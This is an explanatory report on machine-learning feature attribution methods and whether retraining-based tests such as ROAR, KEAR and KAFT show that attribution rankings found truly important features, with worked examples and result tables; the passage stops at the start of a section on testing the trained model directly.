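# Do retraining tests show that an attribution ranking found the truly important features?

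## What an attribution ranking claims, and three meanings of "important"

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input, or feature, contributed to it. Features are pixels in an image classifier, words in a text classifier, and table columns in a credit model, such as income or the number of open bank accounts. A doctor might want to know which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a rejected loan applicant might want to know which entry on the form to change. One popular way to check the scores is to remove or keep the highest-scoring features, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The value of this check depends on what the scores should measure, and researchers have meant at least three different things by an "important" feature.

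A trained model is a fixed mathematical function. It starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training changes using many examples with known correct answers (labels) until a measure of the model's errors, the loss, is small. The trained model then turns any new input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into an output $f(x)$, such as the score for the class "dog". In a small linear model, a feature's coefficient shows its role, but a deep network has millions of interacting numbers, so nobody can read a feature's role directly from them.

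An attribution method takes a model and an input and returns a numerical score for each feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction. Sorting the features by score produces an attribution ranking. The ranking is a weaker claim than the scores because it concerns only their order, for example that one pixel mattered more than another. Some rankings explain a single prediction, and others a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

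### Where the scores come from

The simplest method for neural networks uses the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast a class score changes with each pixel and ranked the pixels by the size of that derivative. They reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight in a linear model is its importance, and that close to any one image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model with the derivatives as its weights.

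A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal (for images, a black picture), moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

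$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the distance is 2 and the integral is ½. The feature therefore scores 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the features' scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP for a version in which the players are a model's features, joining one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order of joining. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the method has to fill in values for the features that have not yet joined, and how it does so matters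 a great deal.

Proofs show that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are each the only method of their class with certain desirable properties, but the two still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a Shapley calculation gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this example, thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The disagreement is large on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

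This disagreement cannot be settled by checking the right answer, because nobody has it. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. People can label a photograph "butterfly" to check a classifier, but they cannot label the pixels by their importance to a particular network, because the network may be responding to the leaf on which the butterfly sits. When a ranking looks wrong or does badly in a test, the cause may be the attribution method, a model that has learned something odd, or the unnatural inputs that the test created. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that distinguished these causes, so they argued from axioms.

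### Reliance, information and causes

The missing answer key is only part of the problem, because "important" has no single meaning that a key could record. If a model predicts a disease from a list of symptoms that includes fever, calling fever important could mean that changing its entry would change the model's output, that anybody could predict the disease well from fever, or that bringing the fever down would affect the disease. Fever can be important in the first two senses but not the third.

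The first question is about **model reliance**, a property of one fixed, trained model: how much its output changes when a feature changes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, who use this term in place of "importance", measure it through the model's errors. For each example they replace the value of the feature with the value from another, independently drawn example, leave everything else as it was, and compute the expected loss of the same model again. Model reliance is the ratio of the two losses:

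$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature made no difference, and a value of 2 means that it doubled the loss. If the model makes no errors, the denominator is zero, and one can use the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$, which they offer as an alternative. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a stricter, functional definition that doesn't involve errors. Under this definition, a feature is irrelevant only if changing it never alters $f(x)$ at any setting of the other features, including settings that never occur in the data.

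**Data information** belongs to no particular model. It is how well the best possible predictor could do with a given set of features $S$. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call it universal predictive power and define it as a reduction in loss:

$$v(S) = \min_{\hat{y}} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat{y}, Y)\big] - \min_{g} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(X_S), Y)\big]$$

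The first term is the loss $\ell$ of the best constant guess, which uses no features. The second is the loss of the best function $g$ of the features in $S$, with no restriction on $g$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, $v(S)$ equals the mutual information between the features in $S$ and the label, which we can measure in bits.

The definition applies to sets of features, and how much a single feature adds depends on which others are in the set. Suppose one instrument records a signal plus a background hum, and a second records only the hum. The second reading carries no information about the signal by itself, but subtracting it from the first removes the hum, so a good model will rely on it heavily. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular attribution methods give suppressors a non-zero score,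 and treats this as a defect because a suppressor has no statistical or causal association with the target. Tampering with the second instrument would change the model's output but not the signal.

**Causal influence** is a property of the world. Raskutti and colleagues write $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_j = x))$ for the distribution of the outcome after somebody sets the feature $X_j$ to $x$, and they count the feature as causally irrelevant if this distribution is the same for every $x$. A feature can have causal influence without improving prediction. If $X$ affects $Y$ only through an intermediate variable $M$, and the data include $M$, then $X$ adds nothing to the prediction, although changing $X$ would change $Y$.

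The word "cause" is ambiguous here because an algorithm's inputs also cause its output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish this causation inside the computer from causal relations among the real things that the features describe. This report calls the first kind reliance. A test that deletes pixels or columns from recorded data and measures accuracy doesn't change anything in the outside world. It could reveal causal influence there only under further assumptions, such as that somebody had assigned the feature values at random, which is not how photographs and medical records are produced. The remaining candidates for what such a test measures are therefore reliance and information.

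### True to the model or true to the data

That conflict became explicit in a debate over how to fill in the missing features in a Shapley calculation. Lundberg and Lee defined the output for a set of known features as a conditional expectation, the average output over cases that share the known values. Because such averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation was conceptually right and the definition wrong, since conditional expectations can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Defenders of the conditional definition objected that drawing features independently produces impossible inputs, such as a tall adult with the weight of an infant, and makes the attributions depend on the model's behaviour on them.

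Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the two camps were answering different questions. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a health survey of 25,535 people, giving it age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Independent filling (which they call interventional) gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional filling (observational) gave it some of the credit, because it correlates with features the model did receive. That credit is an error if the goal is to describe the model, but it may be what someone is looking for if they suspect that a model is reconstructing a sensitive attribute from its correlates.

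Chen and colleagues ran two further experiments, which showed that each version suits a different use. In the first, they used data from a lending site and let each applicant change up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second, they took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

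Each version won on a test that favored it. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how far the output moves when one sets the feature to its average. The loan result was therefore almost certain, and Chen and colleagues explain it in much the same way. In the gene result, some of the apparent difference between explanations came from the model. The first model was a Lasso, a linear method that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. When Chen and colleagues switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over the group, the interventional ranking recovered more of the true genes.

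Later papers draw the same distinction under other names. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call importance for a fitted prediction rule extrinsic and importance in the population intrinsic. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two Shapley versions as a source of controversy. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* because they thought the methods' interpretations differed enough to require one. Under some conditions, the meanings agree about which features are irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues prove one such result for cases where the label is an exact and reasonably smooth function $f$ of the features and the other features do not determine the one being assessed. Photographs fit the second condition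 poorly because neighbouring pixels partly repeat each other.

### A coin flip recorded twice

A small example breaks that condition completely. Let the label $y$ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The data have three features: $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $y$, and $x_3$ is noise from an unrelated coin flip. The trained model is $f(x) = x_1$, which uses only the first feature and is always right. Training could just as well have produced $f(x) = x_2$, since the two features are identical in the data.

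We can measure the model's reliance on $x_1$ by replacing its value with one from an independently drawn example, which raises the error rate from 0 to ½. Doing the same to $x_2$ or $x_3$ changes nothing. Data information, by contrast, is one bit for either copy alone, since each completely determines the label, and zero for the noise. It is still one bit for the two copies together, because neither adds anything to the other.

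| Feature | Model reliance (rise in error rate) | Data information, feature alone | Data information added to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ | 1 bit | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the features by reliance puts $x_1$ first and ties $x_2$ with the noise, while ranking them by what each reveals alone ties $x_1$ with $x_2$ and puts the noise last. The two versions of the Shapley value disagree in the same way, as Janzing and colleagues found in an almost identical case without the noise feature. When both copies equal 1, interventional filling gives $x_1$ a score of ½ and $x_2$ a score of 0, while conditional filling gives each of them ¼. Both results are calculated correctly, and a better model would not remove the conflict, since this one makes no errors.

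Anyone who grades an attribution method on such data has to decide which column of the table to treat as correct, and Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless they target the same notion of importance. This decision is harder to notice when the grade is accuracy after retraining. Fisher and colleagues pointed out that comparing a model trained with a feature to one trained without it involves two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the feature. Hooker and colleagues, who built the best-known retraining test, acknowledged that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the scores, but argued that the result is still informative. This leaves open which kind of importance the test measures, since it grades a ranking by the accuracy of a model retrained on the features that remain.

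## The case for retraining: remove or keep the top features and train again

The deletion test checks a ranking without retraining the model, so it takes little compute. The tester deletes the top-ranked features, for instance by painting the top-ranked pixels of a photograph grey, and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A steep fall could mean that the ranking found what the model was using, but it could also result from distribution shift, a mismatch between training and test inputs. The model was not trained on photographs full of grey patches, and this mismatch can ruin its accuracy whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

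Hooker and colleagues ran the deletion test with a random ranking, with and without retraining. Their ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of what a network needs to recognise the objects, and the fall to 0.5% came mainly from the unfamiliar grey pixels.

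A model treats a fill value such as the average colour as uninformative only if it has learned to, and a network learns this when it is trained on images damaged in that way. It also learns to use whatever clues remain. If it still cannot classify the images, the ranking must have located the information that classifiers need. The test doesn't require knowing the correct ranking or having people judge whether a map of important pixels looks sensible. A random ranking serves as the baseline, since a method that examines the model ought to do better than one that ignores it.

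### How remove-and-retrain works

Hooker and colleagues called their test ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images, then use an attribution method to score every pixel of every image, in the test set as well as the training set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average value for their colour channel. Make separate copies of the dataset with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels replaced.
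3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each damaged training set, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the matching damaged test set.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different networks.
5. Do the same with two control rankings that know nothing about the model. One is random, and the other is a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to pixels where the brightness changes abruptly.

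A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. The study was unusually large for its time, testing 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, and on two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes). Including a version of the test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, this required 540 modified datasets. Training five networks on each took 2,700 runs.

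### A trial on artificial data

Before turning to photographs, Hooker and colleagues tried the test on artificial data in which they knew where the information was. Each example had a label $y$ and 16 features, written together as $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \eta\,\mathbf{d} + \tfrac{1}{10}\big(z\,\mathbf{a} + \epsilon\big)$$

The label is 1 if the random number $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only the first four features depend on $z$. A much stronger disturbance, $\eta$, affects all 16 features, and $\epsilon$ adds a little noise. The experiment fitted a linear model and compared the correct ranking with a random one and with the correct ranking reversed, which put the 12 uninformative features first.

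Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the reversed ranking, so the worst possible ranking scored well on the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed, so ROAR correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

That is a success if "important" means informative about the label. It is less clearly one if "important" means that the model relies on the feature. The 12 features are suppressors: they record the disturbance $\eta$, so a model can use them to subtract it from the other four. If the noise $\epsilon$ is independent in each feature, the best linear weights are proportional to

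$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 1/100}\,\mathbf{d}$$

For the 12 features, the first term is zero but the second generally isn't. The original model uses these features to subtract the disturbance, so deleting them leaves part of it in the calculation. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four informative features alone, so it doesn't need the other 12. The trial supports ROAR as a test of the information in the data, but the steep fall without retraining partly reflected the original model's use of the 12 features.

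### What the 2019 tests found

Hooker and colleagues first tested three basic methods on photographs: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. None did better overall than the random ranking. With 90% of ImageNet's pixels replaced, networks retrained after random removal reached 63.53% accuracy. Removing the pixels that the three methods ranked highest gave accuracies of 66.75%, 68.20% and 70.38%, so each method left more useful information in the images than random removal did. The edge filter also did better than all three, at 65.94%.

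They also tested ways of combining several estimates. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image several times (15 in these experiments), computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. It did no better than chance, and for gradients and Integrated Gradients it did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean, did much better. Applied to plain gradients on ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels replaced, they lowered accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively.

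The similarity of those two figures is no coincidence. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - (\mathbb{E}[g])^2,$$

so where the noisy gradients average out to nearly zero, the two methods give almost the same scores. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the pair did so well. Squaring a single map brought the basic methods only slightly past the random ranking, and averaging without squaring didn't help at all. They did notice that both successful methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. This left open the possibility that smooth or blurred maps score better for reasons unrelated to accuracy about the model.

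### What a drop implies, and what no drop implies

Hooker and colleagues defended using new networks, instead of the one that produced the scores, by explaining what each outcome would mean. They wrote that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and the ranking is a good one. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the inputs were of no use to the model or other inputs carry the same information.

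A good score is therefore more conclusive than a bad one. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) made this point explicitly when they applied ROAR to language models in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. A result significantly below the random curve shows that a ranking is to some degree faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. Any other result leaves its faithfulness unknown. On this reading, the 2019 drop to about 11% is positive evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Integrated Gradients scored no better than chance, but that doesn't yet settle the quality of its explanations, because the lack of a drop could come from a bad ranking or from a good ranking of a model that overlooked some usable pixels.

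Even a drop in accuracy supports the ranking only if the original model used the information that the new networks lack. Some models ignore useful features. A ranking that puts such a feature first is wrong about the model, yet removing the feature can still lower the accuracy of retrained models. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem for algorithms that explicitly select features, and recommended masking the ignored inputs before retraining. They considered deep networks safe because every input can contribute to the prediction, but that doesn't show that every input does contribute.

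A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper described the reverse case. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits by telltale marks in the corners of the images instead of by the digits. A faithful ranking puts the corners first. Once the corners are removed, new networks learn to read the digits, accuracy stays high, and the faithful ranking gets a bad score. The reviewer also asked what ROAR was measuring, since people who consult an attribution map usually want to know how their existing model makes its decisions. The most defensible answer is that ROAR measures how much of the data's information about the label a ranking has located, which is informative about the original model only to the extent that the model used the same information.

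### How researchers have used the test since

Many researchers took the scores at face value. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, used ROAR to support a new method that switches off most of a network's neurons before computing a gradient. Integrated Gradients again did poorly, although it satisfies axioms such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output. They concluded that satisfying axioms was not enough and that interpretability methods needed benchmarks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, reported similar results. When they removed pixels according to Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop or DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, accuracy did not fall until 70% of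 the pixels were gone. They contrasted this with the Shapley value's reputation as the ultimate solution to the attribution problem.

Both groups did much of this work on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images, because retraining on ImageNet took too much computing. This also made the 2019 ImageNet study hard to repeat, and its findings did not fully hold for other kinds of data. Madsen and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two types of language model, replacing words with a neutral mask token. They recomputed the ranking after each round of removal because several words can carry the same information. No method was consistently the best, and the results depended on both the task and the model, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found remarkably consistent results across three image collections. Madsen and colleagues also judged that Integrated Gradients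 was rarely worth the extra computing, which was about 50 times that of a plain gradient.

The score can also depend heavily on how the model was trained. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used DiffROAR, a version of the test that compares retraining on the top-ranked features with retraining on the bottom-ranked ones. Plain gradients scored much better when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. On a dataset of house numbers, with the level set at 10%, gradients from these networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than gradients from standard ones. The attribution formula was the same in both cases, so a low score for gradients on one network is weak evidence against gradients in general.

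ROAR was still in regular use in 2026. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, as ranked by a new variant of Integrated Gradients, cut accuracy after retraining to about 30%, the largest drop among the methods compared. The paper concludes from this that the variant identifies the features essential to the model's decisions, an inference from data to model that the 2019 reviewer had questioned.

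*AGOP-IxG* (2026) applies the test to tables, including one of 45,222 people's incomes and one of 30,000 credit-card holders' payment records. It averages each column's scores over all the rows, then replaces every value in the top-scoring columns with the column's mean. Every row loses the same columns, so the pattern of removal can't reveal a row's label, as it can when the pattern differs from image to image. In a July 2026 survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey rated retraining as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift. They said its main drawback is the computation it requires.

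### Keeping the top features instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which they abbreviated to KAR and later papers to KEAR. It keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with the average colour, so a good ranking preserves accuracy. They found fairly similar results for all the methods, called the test a poor discriminator and put it in an appendix. They suggested that finding some features that are good enough is easier than finding the ones whose removal reduces accuracy most.

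The figures in that appendix also allow a direct comparison between networks trained on the top tenth of a ranking and networks trained on its bottom tenth, because removing the top 90% of pixels is the same as keeping the bottom 10%. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the top tenth, then with the bottom tenth, in per cent.

| Ranking | ImageNet: top / bottom tenth | Birdsnap: top / bottom tenth | Food 101: top / bottom tenth |
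|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 / 63.53 | 37.24 / 38.12 | 68.13 / 68.37 |
| Gradients | 67.63 / 66.75 | 57.51 / 56.08 | 78.82 / 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 / 68.20 | 62.64 / 60.30 | 82.35 / 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 63.25 / 11.09 | 55.32 / 12.40 | 73.05 / 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 53.38 / 10.41 | 55.03 / 9.23 | 74.24 / 15.69 |

When we keep the top features and retrain, Integrated Gradients beats SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on all three datasets, which is the reverse of the result when we remove them. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared does no better than chance and VarGrad does ten points worse.

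The table also suggests why Integrated Gradients did so badly under removal. Its top tenth of pixels is much more useful than a random tenth, but its bottom tenth also beats random, by 22 points on Birdsnap. Plain gradients show the same pattern, and both methods put pixels with strongly negative scores at the bottom of the ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad cannot give negative scores, so their bottom tenth holds the pixels with scores closest to zero, and networks learn very little from those. But negative scores may not be the whole explanation, because the edge filter shows a weaker version of the same pattern without using the model or the labels. On Birdsnap, its top and bottom tenths gave 44.81% and 44.33%, both well above random.

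When Hooker and colleagues discussed why squaring helped, they noted that squaring makes a ranking depend only on the size of each score, and that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one. But they didn't connect this to the basic methods' poor results when the top features were removed.

### The problem of negative scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) based a revised test on that connection in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. When a method explains why a network labelled an image as a 7, a negative score marks a pixel that counted against 7, often because it supported another digit. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the strongly negative ones last. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue.

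An invented example shows how the surviving pixels can help a new network. Suppose that an upright stroke appears in 60 out of 100 sevens, in 90 out of 100 ones, and in no other digit. In the original data, 60 of the 150 images with this stroke, or 40%, are sevens. In the ones, the stroke is strong evidence for the correct label, so it gets a high score and ROAR deletes it. In the sevens, it points to the wrong digit, so it gets a negative score and survives. After the removal, only sevens still have the stroke, so a retrained network can use it to identify all 60 with certainty.

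Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define "secondary evidence" as features that are informative about one class but more informative about another, and show that the mutual information between these features and the first class rises after removal. The proof uses a first-order approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class itself. It also implies that the extra accuracy comes from the removal, which turned the stroke from an ambiguous clue into a reliable one. In this respect the sign issue resembles mask leakage, in which the pattern of removed pixels reveals the label.

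Negative scores can even fall on parts of the object that raised the network's score for the correct class. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, then use softmax to turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that the classes "seven" and "one" are tied at 50%, and that a group of pixels adds 1 to the raw score for "seven" and 2 to the raw score for "one". The probability of "seven" becomes $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or about 27%. The pixels raised the raw score for "seven" but lowered its probability, so an explanation of the probability correctly gives them a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such features weak positive contributors, and argue that negative scores on the object do not necessarily mean the explanation is bad.

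The argument explains part of the 2019 results well. It shows how a sensible ranking can do worse than chance, and it is consistent with the finding that the features Integrated Gradients ranked in the bottom tenth were useful. But it doesn't explain the whole gap. Ranking features by size alone should fix the sign problem, and squaring the basic maps ranks them this way. When Hooker and colleagues squared those maps, accuracy fell only slightly below the random curve. With SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, it fell more than 50 points below the curve on ImageNet.

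### Why keeping might ask the better question

One remedy is to remove features in order of the absolute value of their scores, which Cai and colleagues write as |ROAR|. Another is to keep the top features, as in KEAR, so that those with negative scores are removed first. In an example presented in March 2026, Cai and colleagues changed 90% of the features according to Integrated Gradients and compared the retrained accuracy with that after random removal. It was 22.63 points higher with KEAR, 1.8 points higher with ROAR and 6.06 points lower with |ROAR|. KEAR should preserve accuracy and the other two should reduce it, so Integrated Gradients did worse than random only under ROAR.

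They prefer keeping the top features because it requires less of a ranking. To do well under removal, a ranking must include among its top features every feature that could help any new model, even those the original model never used, because one surviving copy of some information can be enough to keep accuracy high. Under keeping, the top features only have to suffice for the task. Keeping therefore tests whether the features a method puts first are useful, rather than whether it has found everything relevant. It still doesn't fully test which features the original model used, since a new network can also learn from features that the original ignored.

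Keeping the top features may be the better test, but it looked weak in 2019. The extended version of the paper by Cai and colleagues (2025) attributes this to a mixed comparison. Some of the 18 methods in the earlier study gave signed scores and others, such as VarGrad, did not. When the top features are removed, the sign issue keeps accuracy up for the signed methods but doesn't affect the unsigned ones. The large gap between the two groups made ROAR seem good at telling methods apart.

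The 2019 figures support this. Among gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, keeping separates good methods from bad about as well as removal does. With 90% of the pixels replaced, the gap between the best and worst of the three is 3.6 points for removal and 3.4 for keeping on ImageNet, 4.2 and 5.1 on Birdsnap, and 5.2 and 5.0 on Food 101.

### Fine-tuning instead of full retraining

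Cai and colleagues also wanted to make the test faster. Their KAFT (keep and fine-tune) adjusts the original trained network on a fifth of the training images instead of training a new one from scratch. KAFT-C adjusts only the last layer, the classification head, which turns the network's internal description of an image into class scores. With a tenth of the training images and a tenth as many passes through them, KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than KEAR.

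Freezing the layers also keeps most of the network that produced the explanation in place, so a ranking scores highly only if those layers can still use the pixels it keeps. This partly answers the old complaint that ROAR tests the wrong model. A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the features with the largest absolute scores and again adjusts only the last layer. For a good ranking, accuracy should stay above the random curve in KAFT-C and fall below it in |RAFT-C|. The area between the two curves, up to 90% removal, gives a single score.

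KAFT-C takes less computation than full retraining, but it also corrects less of the distribution shift. In the extended version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after random removal of 90% of the pixels is 63.34% with full retraining, 42.17% when the whole network is fine-tuned on part of the data, and 19.12% when only the last layer can change. Guessing would give 10%. The frozen layers have never learned to handle damaged images, and a new last layer can only partly make up for this. KAFT-C does stay closer to the original model than full retraining does, so it is best seen as a compromise between retraining and the deletion test.

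Cai and colleagues ran the paired test on ImageNet with two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and SwinT. SwinT is a transformer, a newer design than the convolutional ResNet50. The methods included Gradient × Input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value; Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines; and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the images along the path from the baseline. Higher scores are better.

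| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × Input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet50 but came close to failing on SwinT. With half the pixels replaced, SwinT's accuracy was 52.0% when the top-ranked pixels were kept, 48.0% when they were removed, and 45.4% when pixels were removed at random. Removing the supposedly most important pixels therefore lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

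Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the collapse. First, the path from the baseline to the image may cross a long flat stretch where the gradient carries little information. As support, they point out that Integrated Gradients scored about as low on SwinT as Gradient × Input, which uses a single gradient. Second, interactions between features can cancel out. For the function $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1-x_2)^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the two features are equal all along the straight path, so the gradient is zero throughout. Both features therefore get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off that line, which could explain why the smoothed version did well on both networks.

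In the table, plain gradients scored close to zero on one network and below zero on the other, and Integrated Gradients worked on only one of them. These results don't support the conclusion Cai and colleagues drew in their March 2026 presentation, that most of the explainers are reliable.

### The expectation that Integrated Gradients should win

Another difficulty is that Cai and colleagues count agreement with their own theoretical expectations as evidence for their new tests, KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C. Before their first experiments, they predict on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad, and that SmoothGrad should beat plain gradients. They then run ROAR and the new tests on three small image datasets. ROAR gives a different order on each dataset, and they call its assessments misleading. The new tests rank Integrated Gradients first on all three.

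But such a test is supposed to establish, among other things, how good Integrated Gradients is. The method's completeness axiom concerns only the sum of the attribution scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on the ten per cent of pixels with the highest scores will classify well. Cai and colleagues offer no theorem that connects the two. Khakzar and colleagues started from the same conflict between axioms and ROAR scores but concluded that the axioms were insufficient. We can't tell from the ROAR scores alone which group was right.

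The results on SwinT show the problem more clearly. Cai and colleagues blamed the test when Integrated Gradients did badly under ROAR, but blamed Integrated Gradients when it did badly under their own tests. Similarly, they took changes in ROAR's order across datasets and networks as a sign of distortion, but treated the change between ResNet50 and SwinT as a discovery about the method. Either explanation could be right in each case, but agreement with an expected order is evidence for a test only if disagreement could count against it.

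The experiments may also favour Integrated Gradients, because they replace removed pixels with the same baseline that the method uses to compute its scores. SmoothGrad and plain gradients have no baseline. Cai and colleagues consider the match appropriate, since an explanation relative to black pixels should be tested with black pixels. That is reasonable for judging whether Integrated Gradients does what it was designed to do, but it is a weaker basis for ranking it above methods designed to do something else.

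The lead was also not always large. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 pixels changed, the extended version gives KEAR accuracies of 83.86% for Integrated Gradients and 83.45% for SmoothGrad, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In |RAFT-C| on the same data, Integrated Gradients left an accuracy of 19.65%, slightly higher, and therefore worse, than the 19.12% for random removal.

Some of the evidence does not depend on the expected order of the methods. The argument about negative scores would hold even if Integrated Gradients were a poor method, and the 2019 table of top and bottom tenths is consistent with it. The extended version also proposes reading KEAR and ROAR together, since networks trained on the top features of any good ranking should do better than networks trained on its bottom ones. Integrated Gradients passes this test by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11.3 points on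 STL-10, another small image collection. SmoothGrad and plain gradients fail on both, because their bottom tenth was slightly more useful to a new network than their top tenth. These comparisons still concern what new networks can learn from the pixels. A tester who wants to know whether a ranking was right about the original network needs to measure that network or know in advance what it uses.

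## The case for testing the trained model as it stands

An explanation of a prediction should describe the trained model that made it. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know how the model that processed the application reached its decision. A test that trains new models does not measure that. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, object that ROAR uses a different model each time the tester removes more features, so it tends to explain the dataset and the model family rather than the model of interest.

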